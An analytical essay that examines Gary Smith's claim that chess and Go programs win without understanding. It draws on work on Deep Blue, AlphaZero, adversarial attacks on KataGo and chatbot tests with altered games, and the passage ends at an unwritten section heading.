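# Gary Smith on Chess and Go Programs: Narrow Skill and General Intelligence

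## Gary Smith and the programs he writes about

Gary Smith, born in 1945, is an American economist, emeritus professor at Pomona College in California, and longtime critic of bad statistics. He earned his doctorate at Yale, taught there for most of the 1970s, and joined Pomona in 1981. Much of his research tests striking claims and finds them unsupported. Pomona College's profile, *Gary N. Smith*, lists a paper called "The Baseball Hall of Fame Is Not the Kiss of Death", which rejects the claim that election to the Hall shortens a player's life. His interest in artificial intelligence grew out of data mining, in which a computer searches large data sets for patterns without a theory of why they should exist. His book *The AI Delusion* (Oxford University Press, 2018) opens with chapters titled "Intelligent or obedient?", "Doing without thinking" and "Symbols without context", then turns to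 statistics. It argues that computers can win at chess and Go without understanding anything, and that people impressed by the wins trust computers with decisions that computers should not make. Smith has since extended his criticism to chatbots. In Mind Matters' June 2026 podcast *Mind Over Models*, he was still arguing that they have limited practical economic value.

Readers need to know something about how the programs win to judge the part of the thesis that concerns games. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaZero, which beat the best chess programs twenty years later, used very different methods, but both looked ahead at possible moves.

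### Looking ahead

Game-tree search means working through possible moves and replies to find the move with the best guaranteed or expected result. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all of it. Number the squares 1 to 9 from the top left. X holds 1, 2 and 9, O holds 4, 5 and 8, and it is X's turn:

```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | O | X
```

Score a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for O as −1. X has three moves.

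- **Square 3** completes the top row. The game is over, and the move is worth +1.
- **Square 6** blocks O's middle row and leaves 3 and 7 empty. If O takes 7, X takes 3 and wins. If O takes 3, X takes 7 and the board is full with no line on it. O prefers the draw, so the move is worth 0.
- **Square 7** leaves the middle row open. O takes 6 and wins. O could also take 3, after which X takes 6 and draws, but a competent O will not oblige. The move is worth −1.

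So X plays 3. The procedure assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, and it passes values back from the ends of the game to the present position. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, write the rule in one line. A finished game is worth its result, and any other position s is worth

v(s) = max over moves a of −v(f(s, a)),

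where f(s, a) is the position after move a, and v always takes the side of the player whose turn it is. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

A program can safely skip some of this work. Suppose it examines square 6 first and finds a value of 0. It then examines square 7 and finds that O can win by taking 6. It doesn't need to examine O's other reply, because square 6 is already better for X than a loss. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning, and the strongest chess programs relied on it for decades.

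The same rule could in principle settle chess and Go, but these games have too many possible positions. With b legal moves in a typical position and a game d moves long, there are roughly b^d sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues take b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, which gives about 10^123 sequences. For Go they use 250 and 150, which gives about 10^360. Many sequences lead to the same position, so there are fewer positions than sequences, but still too many to examine. Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to Deep Blue, gives 10^40 legal chess positions in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10^47. Even at Kasparov's lower figure, a machine that examined 200 million positions a second would need more than 10^24 years.

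### Deep Blue

Every strong program therefore stops its search early and uses an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good a position is without playing the game to its end. In classical chess programs, people wrote this rule. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its usual form: a list of features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight and added up. The sum is reliable only when the position is quiet. If a queen is about to be captured, a simple count of pieces is badly wrong, so the program plays out pending captures before scoring the position.

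IBM's Deep Blue belonged to this family. It ran on special chess chips, and its engineers tuned its evaluation function with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a champion checkers program, estimated in *A Gamut of Games* (2001) that Kasparov examined about two a second.

Kasparov had won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, after the two were tied going into the sixth and last game. In the first game of the rematch, Deep Blue gave up a piece for no good reason, and Kasparov could explain the move only as human interference or real ingenuity. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of the field, Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, revealed long afterwards that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to settle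 on a best move and produced one at random. According to the same account, the move troubled Kasparov until he made the blunder that lost him the match.

Kasparov later said that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", though he added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock made him feel no better. In 2010, he also complained that every new chess program still picked its moves with ideas from the 1960s and 1970s. The complaint was fair at the time, but advances in Go programs made it outdated within a few years.

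### AlphaGo

The classical method worked poorly for Go because there are far more moves to consider than in chess and nobody could write a good evaluation function. Chess pieces have approximate values, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on the whole board. According to *Learning to Play*, researchers never found rules of thumb that worked.

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built the Go program AlphaGo using neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the outputs fit the examples. AlphaGo's policy network took in a board position and gave each legal move a probability, which reduced the number of moves worth searching. Its value network took in a position and predicted the winner, doing the job of an evaluation function.

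DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with a previous best of 44%. DeepMind then improved the network through self-play, having it play many games against earlier versions of itself and adjusting its parameters toward moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, the team generated 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game, and trained the value network on them. They had first tried training it on human games, but it memorized the outcomes, and its error on unseen games was about twice its error on the training games.

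The search was also of a different kind. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers already used, samples lines of play and averages the results. In the tic-tac-toe position, if both sides play at random after X takes square 6, half the games end in a win for X and half in a draw, for an average of +0.5. The true value is 0, and the average is too high because a random O blunders half the time. As samples accumulate, the search tries the replies that have worked best for O more often, and the average falls toward 0.

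In each sample, AlphaGo moves down the tree by choosing, at every position, the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of that move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the move has been visited. Moves the policy network favors therefore tend to be tried early, but as their visits increase, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on their results. At the end of the line, the program averages the value network's prediction and the result of a quick game played out from there. After thousands of samples, it plays the move it has visited most.

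AlphaGo was far stronger than any earlier Go program. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Raw speed accounts for little of this result, since AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Even without search, its self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

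A stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in March 2016. Lee won only the fourth game, after he played move 78, which the networks had not rated as likely. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's builders, explained that the networks then failed to guide the program to the right reply. A program that searches mainly the moves its networks favor can go wrong when the networks rate moves poorly.

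In his 2019 essay on Oxford University Press' blog, *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, Smith discusses the board-game wins alongside the computer Watson's victory on the quiz show Jeopardy. He writes that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2016, but its opponent that year was Lee Sedol. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version in May 2017. The error does not affect Smith's argument, but the two versions differed. Andy Okun, who reported from the Ke Jie match in Wuzhen, China, wrote that the program there needed a tenth of the computation of the one that had beaten Lee.

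### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Up to this point human play had always been somewhere in the recipe. In 2017 DeepMind took it out. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and knew only the rules. A single network replaced the earlier two. For each position it gives a set of move probabilities p and a predicted result v, and its training repeats a simple cycle. The program plays itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search yields its own probabilities π, which are usually better than the network's first guess, and the finished game yields a winner z. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

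l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better probabilities to train on.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time controls of that match, and won 100–0. During training it discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some that were previously unknown. Oddly, it was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things beginners learn. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the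 self-taught program.

Looking ahead still mattered a great deal. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network played whichever move it rated highest and scored 3,055, a little below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces return to the board on the captor's side. Silver and colleagues matched it against the leading program in each game, 100 games at a time and one minute a move:

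| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times somewhat overstate the method's efficiency, since 5,000 of Google's specialized processors were generating the games. In the chess match, AlphaZero ran on four such processors and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads, so the score compares whole systems and cannot isolate the effect of the method. Still, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The computation needed for training soon fell. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that a program called KataGo cut it by a factor of about 50 compared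 with similar methods, and trained in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

DeepMind used almost the same method to train AlphaZero for each game, but it trained a separate network from scratch each time, and the one that beat Stockfish had no training in shogi. When *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong", that is true of the training method but not of any one trained player. Each player also started with the exact rules of its game, which the search used to work out what every move would lead to, and with inputs and outputs that engineers had designed for that game's board and pieces.

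## Smith's argument that winning at games is not understanding

Smith makes parts of the argument in his essays, and reviewers of *The AI Delusion* quote other parts from the book. Together they give three premises and a conclusion:

1. A game program follows instructions or calculates.
2. It does not know what its symbols refer to.
3. Real decisions, such as whether to take a job or buy a house, need that knowledge.
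4. So skill at games is no evidence that a computer is intelligent "in any meaningful sense of the word".

The first premise applies a claim Smith makes about computers in general. Katherine Oktober Matthews, in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, her review of the book, quotes him as saying that following rules is "very different from the instinctive intelligence that humans acquire". For the second, the review in City Journal repeats his example of a program that searches stories for the word "betrayal". The program misses a story about betrayal that never uses the word, and wrongly picks out one that uses it in passing. The third premise and the conclusion come from his 2019 essay for Oxford University Press, where he writes that deciding whether to take a job offer is very different from seeing that a bishop move gives checkmate.

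That contrast is fair. The rules of chess specify the legal moves, their effects and how the winner is decided, and a job applicant has no similar rules. But the contrast shows only that the tasks differ. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that real decisions *need* understanding.

The three premises also don't establish the conclusion. If they are all true, a chess program's wins don't qualify it to judge a job offer, but the wins could still be evidence of intelligence. To rule that out, Smith needs a further premise, that nothing is intelligent without understanding. The book includes this premise in a line Matthews quotes: "to be intelligent, one has to understand what one is talking about." By understanding, Smith means knowing what symbols refer to in the world and why things happen, not just which outputs succeed. Most of the disagreement about his argument is about that definition.

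### The Scrabble champion

Smith's favorite comparison is with Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who has won the French-language Scrabble world championship twice without knowing what the words mean. Longreads' *from ted to pernoctated scrabbles best player knows no limits* (2024) repeats a report that he had memorized much of the 386,000-word French list before his 2015 win. According to Language Log's *God of Scrabble*, which quotes *The Guardian*, he memorized the dictionary in nine weeks. In 2024 he won the Spanish world title, against more than 150 competitors, without speaking Spanish either.

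The comparison shows that a player can be the best in the world at a word game without knowing what the words mean. Winning French Scrabble titles therefore does not prove that a player understands French, and Smith urges the same caution about computers that win games.

But the comparison also counts against Smith's argument. Scrabble rewards valid strings of letters, good use of the board and a sense of which tiles remain, whatever the words mean. Richards surely understands Scrabble even though he doesn't understand French. If AlphaZero is like him, it might understand chess and nothing else, a possibility that Smith's conclusion rules out.

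### The tree and the axe

Smith's other main example is a sentence: "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick." Here "it" refers to the tree, but if "small" replaces "thick", "it" refers to the axe. The two versions have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know something about trees and axes to tell which is meant. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a collection of them as a test of machine intelligence.

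In 2019 Smith wrote that the schemas were very difficult for computers because they lack the experience of the world needed to put words in context. According to Mind Matters, he argues that computers can't tell what "it" means because they don't understand any of the words in the sentence.

Computers were already getting Winograd schemas right. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019. These were large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, with further training on sentences of this kind. Brown, Mann and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88% in 2020 without the further training. They also found that 132 of the 273 test schemas had appeared in GPT-3's training text in some form. The overlap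 had only a small effect, since accuracy was less than three percentage points lower on the schemas their check had not flagged.

In a 2021 essay for Mind Matters, *The Great American Novel Will Not be Written by a Computer*, Smith discussed GPT-3 at length but still listed computers' "struggles with the Winograd schema challenge" as a sign that they don't know what words mean.

Smith can therefore no longer use the schemas as he did. He inferred a lack of understanding from programs' failure to resolve the sentences, and programs now resolve them. These programs have never seen a tree, so either the task doesn't require experience of trees or text is an adequate substitute. Their success doesn't refute premise 2, however, because a model might exploit regularities in how people use words. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two skeptics Smith quotes with approval,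 do not take the scores as proof of common sense.

The schemas are evidence only about programs that process language, and AlphaZero does not process language. Testing Smith's premises on game programs requires examining how those programs handle games.

### Learning how and knowing why

Premise 1 fits Deep Blue well, since people designed its evaluation function, but it fits AlphaZero badly. AlphaZero learned its evaluation through self-play, without being told that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

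Smith could make the weaker claim that AlphaZero still only does arithmetic. That is true of every possible program, so it isn't evidence about chess programs in particular. To reach his conclusion, he would also have to claim that nothing that works by calculation can understand, which his opponents deny.

Smith has a better reply in a later essay, *Computers May Know "How" but They Still Don't Know "Why"*, where he imagines a robot cyclist that learns by trial and error. After enough practice and collisions, it might become cautious around cars pulling out of a shopping center, but it would not know why caution makes sense or why it is safer to check the driver's eyes. Here Smith accepts that machines can learn, but argues that training gives them know-how without knowledge of causes.

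Smith's historical example is the *Vasa*, a Swedish warship that sank in 1628, twenty minutes into its first voyage. Its builder, Henrik Hybertsson, knew how to build a 108-foot ship with one gun deck but not why such a ship was stable. When the king ordered a longer keel and a second gun deck, Hybertsson assumed that he could extend the familiar design. The story is a good warning that know-how can fail in new conditions, but it also weakens Smith's conclusion. Hybertsson was obviously intelligent even though he didn't understand why his ships were stable, so a lack of such understanding can't be enough to show that a program is unintelligent.

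### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for anything that resembles a reason for its moves. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

They drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and computed the value of many familiar chess concepts for each. Some came from the hand-written evaluation function of the program Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move. The team programmed another 116 themselves. They then ran the positions through AlphaZero's network, which has 20 main layers, each producing 16,384 numbers. For each concept and layer they fitted a probe, a formula of the form

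g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of numbers from the layer, and w and b are chosen to make g as close as possible to the concept's value. The network itself stayed fixed, and a penalty on the size of the weights made the probe rely on only a small part of the layer. If so simple a formula can recover king safety in positions it was not fitted to, the layer already holds that information in an accessible form.

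The team fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0.

The probes detected little at the start of training, but at around step 32,000 of a million, the scores for many concepts began to climb steeply. In the longer 2021 version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, the r² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward after 64,000 steps. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. In a separate test, the team predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the difference in piece counts alone, and the value this implied for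 each piece settled near the conventional one.

Some concepts, many of them involving pawns, never appeared. A high score shows only a correlation. The network may be tracking something that usually accompanies king safety, or it may hold the information without using it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and in 2021 called the question of whether a network "really" computes a concept "philosophically tricky".

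Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. In a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The team searched for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along an inferior one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.) Among the lists that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest total weight. It is a candidate for the idea behind the plan.

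The team then filtered the candidate concepts. For each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for those concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games.

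Finally, Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. According to the 2023 version of their paper, three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

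| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 afterward. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. This seemingly pointless detour makes a later queen sacrifice work because the pawn has moved. After studying this puzzle and others on the same concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones, having solved none before.

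The evidence is thin, because the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues concede that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think players this strong already do so. Still, the two studies make it hard to maintain that AlphaZero's numbers are unrelated to what matters in chess.

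### Why the board is not the world

Smith can accept all of this and keep most of premise 2. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input, which is a chess position with some record of earlier moves. King safety fits that definition, but the ideas that chess is a game, that people care about winning it, and that a king was once a ruler do not. The method could only have found concepts about the board, and AlphaZero's training exposed it to nothing else.

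A small example shows why skill at a game can't settle what the symbols refer to. Fill the tic-tac-toe grid like this:

```
 2 | 7 | 6
---+---+---
 9 | 5 | 1
---+---+---
 4 | 3 | 8
```

The numbers 1 to 9 can be arranged in a tic-tac-toe grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. If two players take turns claiming these numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins, they are in effect playing tic-tac-toe. A program that plays one game perfectly can play the other perfectly with the same calculations, and nothing in its play determines whether its symbols stand for squares or numbers. In the same way, AlphaZero's network could be playing chess or an abstract puzzle with the same structure.

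Premise 2 is therefore true if it means that AlphaZero doesn't connect its symbols to the world beyond the game, but doubtful if it means that the symbols mean nothing to the program even within the game. Smith's argument needs the first reading, though his comparison of computers with blind rule-followers suggests the second.

### The moving standard

Supporters of AI have long complained about arguments like Smith's. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "That's not thinking". The blog Daring Fireball reposted the passage in 2016 under the heading "The AI Effect".

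In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted that people generally thought skillful chess required thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", as Smith does.

It is reasonable to stop using a test once it turns out to measure something other than broad intelligence. People once assumed that great chess required broad intelligence, because every great player they knew of was a person, and Deep Blue showed that they were wrong. The complaint about dropping tests that computers pass is stronger against Smith's use of Winograd schemas, because he chose that test himself as one that computers failed for lack of understanding, and they then passed it. Failures shouldn't count as evidence against understanding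 if no performance could ever count as evidence for it.

A critic can avoid the complaint by stating in advance what would count. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, did so in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Leaving out weights for how much each task and level of skill matters, his measure is the average over tasks of

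generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what a system has built in, experience is what it gets from practice, and generalization difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practiced on. Chollet argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough priors or experience, so skill alone is weak evidence of its intelligence.

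Deep Blue's skill came largely from priors, in the form of chess knowledge that people wrote into it, while AlphaZero's came from experience. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. The comparison is rough because people also have eyes and brains shaped by evolution and learn from books and teachers, and Chollet's measure would count all of that too. AlphaZero also deserves some credit for generalizing, because it plays well in positions that never came up in its training.

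On this account, Smith's conclusion becomes more modest and easier to test. Winning at chess is weak evidence of general intelligence when the winner needed enormous practice at chess alone. The measure leaves out reference to the world, which Smith cares about most, but it applies to people and programs alike, and its results can contradict him. They already do for Richards, his example of skill without understanding. Richards learned remarkably fast, mastering enough of a foreign dictionary in nine weeks to beat the best French-speaking players, and he later won in Spanish as well.

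## What happens when the rules or the game change

Smith made a claim about game programs that is easy to test in *Phantom patterns*, an essay that IAI News published in August 2020. He granted that computers beat the best human players at chess, Go and other board games, but said they "would lose to an amateur if there were a last-minute rule change."

Whether that is true depends on what changes to the program are allowed between the announcement and the first move. If none are allowed, Smith is right almost by definition, since a chess program has no way to take in an announcement. If its makers have a minute to edit the code, or a week to retrain it, the outcome is much less obvious. In a harder test than the one Smith proposed, nobody states the rules and the player has to work them out.

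### Editing the rules

In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, X holds 1, 2 and 9, O holds 4, 5 and 8, and X wins at once by taking 3. Suppose the organizers announce just before X moves that three in a row now loses.

If X takes square 3, X completes the top row and loses immediately. If X takes 6, O takes 7, and X has to fill square 3 and lose. If X takes 7, O takes 3, because 6 would complete O's own middle row. X then takes 6, and the game is a draw.

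| X's move | Value under ordinary rules | Value if three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 |

Under the new rule, playing 3 loses instead of winning, and the only move that saves the game is the one that used to be the worst. A program that looks up stored best moves would play 3 and lose to a child who had heard the rule change, and so would a program that searches every line to the end but still scores three in a row as a win.

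The search procedure can stay the same, but a person has to change the score for completing a line from +1 to −1. With that small edit, the procedure picks 7.

Editing the rules in the code would help less in chess, because the search rarely reaches the end of the game. AlphaZero's search would follow the new rule immediately, but its network would still judge positions by the old ones. How badly it played would depend on the change. If giving checkmate lost the game, the network's judgments would be almost backward, and an amateur might well win. If the new rule banned castling, most of what the network had learned about pieces and pawns would still apply, and an amateur would be very unlikely to beat it. This is a guess, because DeepMind trained new networks for its experiment with changed chess rules instead of testing the old one.

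### Training again

In that experiment, described in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues changed the rules of chess in nine ways. They wanted to find livelier forms of the game, because so many professional games end in draws or follow openings that the players prepared in advance. Two variants restrict castling. Others let pawns move backward or sideways, let players capture their own pieces, or count stalemate as a win. The team trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant for a million steps, using the same settings.

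The new networks adapted to details of the new rules. In a variant where pawns can never move two squares at once, AlphaZero put a knight on a square that would look wrong in ordinary chess, because a pawn could advance two squares and attack two knights together. Under the new rule, the pawn couldn't get there in one move. In "torpedo" chess, where pawns may move two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 54.0% in games played at one minute per move, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess.

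These players would surely have beaten any amateur, but their exact strength is hard to judge because there were no established programs or champions to test them against. Tomašev and colleagues relied partly on the judgment of Kramnik, who was on the team, and argued that such small rule changes should leave AlphaZero about as strong as before.

Still, each AlphaZero network started from random play, so retraining produced a new narrow skill each time, with nothing carried over from ordinary chess. The grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones could use everything they already knew when they played a no-castling match in December 2019. The experiment can't show that transfer was impossible, because the team chose to train each network from scratch.

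AlphaZero also needed the exact rules of each game for its search. DeepMind's later program MuZero instead learned from play to predict what its search needed. Tomašev and colleagues note that it matched AlphaZero at chess without an exact simulator and could also learn Atari video games. Game programs can therefore do without hand-coded rules. But MuZero still learned through long training, which does not help with a last-minute change.

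### Losing under the ordinary rules

The Go program KataGo has lost to an amateur many times under the unchanged rules of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies when looking ahead.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the team barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

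They trained another, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations a move, which Wang and colleagues consider enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

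The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but people can copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus reports that Pelrine also won a series against a top program 14–1, and concludes that we can never be sure such systems can apply what they have learned to new circumstances.

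This is better evidence for Smith than his own hypothetical case. A ring of stones is legal, and people can explain to a novice how to defend one. KataGo had played an enormous number of games without learning to judge rings correctly. A human champion might have blind spots too. Human players had used KataGo for years without discovering its weakness, and nobody can train an attacker against a frozen copy of a champion. But a champion who lost a ring of stones this way would probably see what had gone wrong and avoid it in the next game. KataGo could improve only through further training.

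KataGo's developers supplied that training from December 2022, starting a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but began to win again after more training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team trained a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models. This tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that KataGo's convolutional network judges groups of stones too locally.

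| Defender | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
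| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games in the table won only 4% when the defender ran 4,096 simulations a move. Each defender also learned to beat the particular attacks in its training, but it didn't learn the general point about rings, so a slightly different ring usually worked. Since the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its misjudgments.

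The gift attack differs from the others. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but that capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule makes illegal.

### Telling a chatbot about the change

A large language model can accept a new rule written as a sentence, which no chess program can do. Smith's 2025 chatbot tests therefore examined a different kind of system from the one his prediction was about.

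Early that year he described "90-degree tic-tac-toe" to four chatbots, including OpenAI's o1, as a game played on the usual grid after a quarter turn to the right. An empty grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so this is ordinary tic-tac-toe. The statistician Andrew Gelman reproduces the answers in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*. o1 wrote that play "might remain the same", but when Smith asked which direction would be harder for experts, its answer was a left rotation. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave the same answer, explaining that a left turn would disrupt the players' "muscle memory".

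In Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Smith recounts a more probing test by Abhijit Mahabal and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Mahabal described to o1 a form of chess in which knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves. The piece next to each rook still moves like a knight, so only the names have changed. o1's response was that the variant added "a fresh layer of complexity". At Hofstadter's suggestion, Mahabal then added that the knight would look like a bishop and the bishop like a knight, so the board would look ordinary too. After 28 seconds, o1 produced 1,406 words of advice on the game as if it were unfamiliar.

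o1 clearly failed here, because it had accurate descriptions of both changes and didn't work out that they canceled each other. AlphaZero could not have made this mistake, because its calculations don't use the names of the pieces.

GPT-5's answers in August 2025 were more mixed. In the transcript Smith published in Mind Matters as *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out "Rotated" Tic-Tac-Toe*, it repeatedly described the rotated game as mathematically the same as the ordinary one. It then wrote that people would find the rotated game harder, and when Smith asked for a ranking, it listed a right turn as the most confusing, followed by a left turn and then a half turn. One reason it gave was that a quarter turn makes rows into columns. That could confuse players if the grid already had marks on it, but the rotation came before the game began.

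Smith argues in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a "PhD-level Expert" Is ChatGPT 5.0?* that a system that understood its words would know that the rotation changes neither how the game looks nor how it is played. GPT-5 correctly said that the play was unchanged but wrongly said that the look was different. Smith's request for a ranking also implied that there was a difference, though a good adviser would have said there was none.

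Smith says he gave GPT-5 three prompts and reported every one, so he did not pick the worst of many answers. But one conversation can't show how often a model makes a mistake, and other people got better results. A reader of Gelman's blog tried the rotation on OpenAI's o3-mini and got the reply that there was "really no strategic difference." The reply also named the grid's symmetry group, though it still suggested that the turn might confuse newcomers. Later, readers reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking recognized the relabeled chess immediately, while Google's Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode and corrected itself in its slower one. By then, as one reader pointed out, the puzzle was on the internet, and the models might have found the answer there.

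### Working out unstated rules

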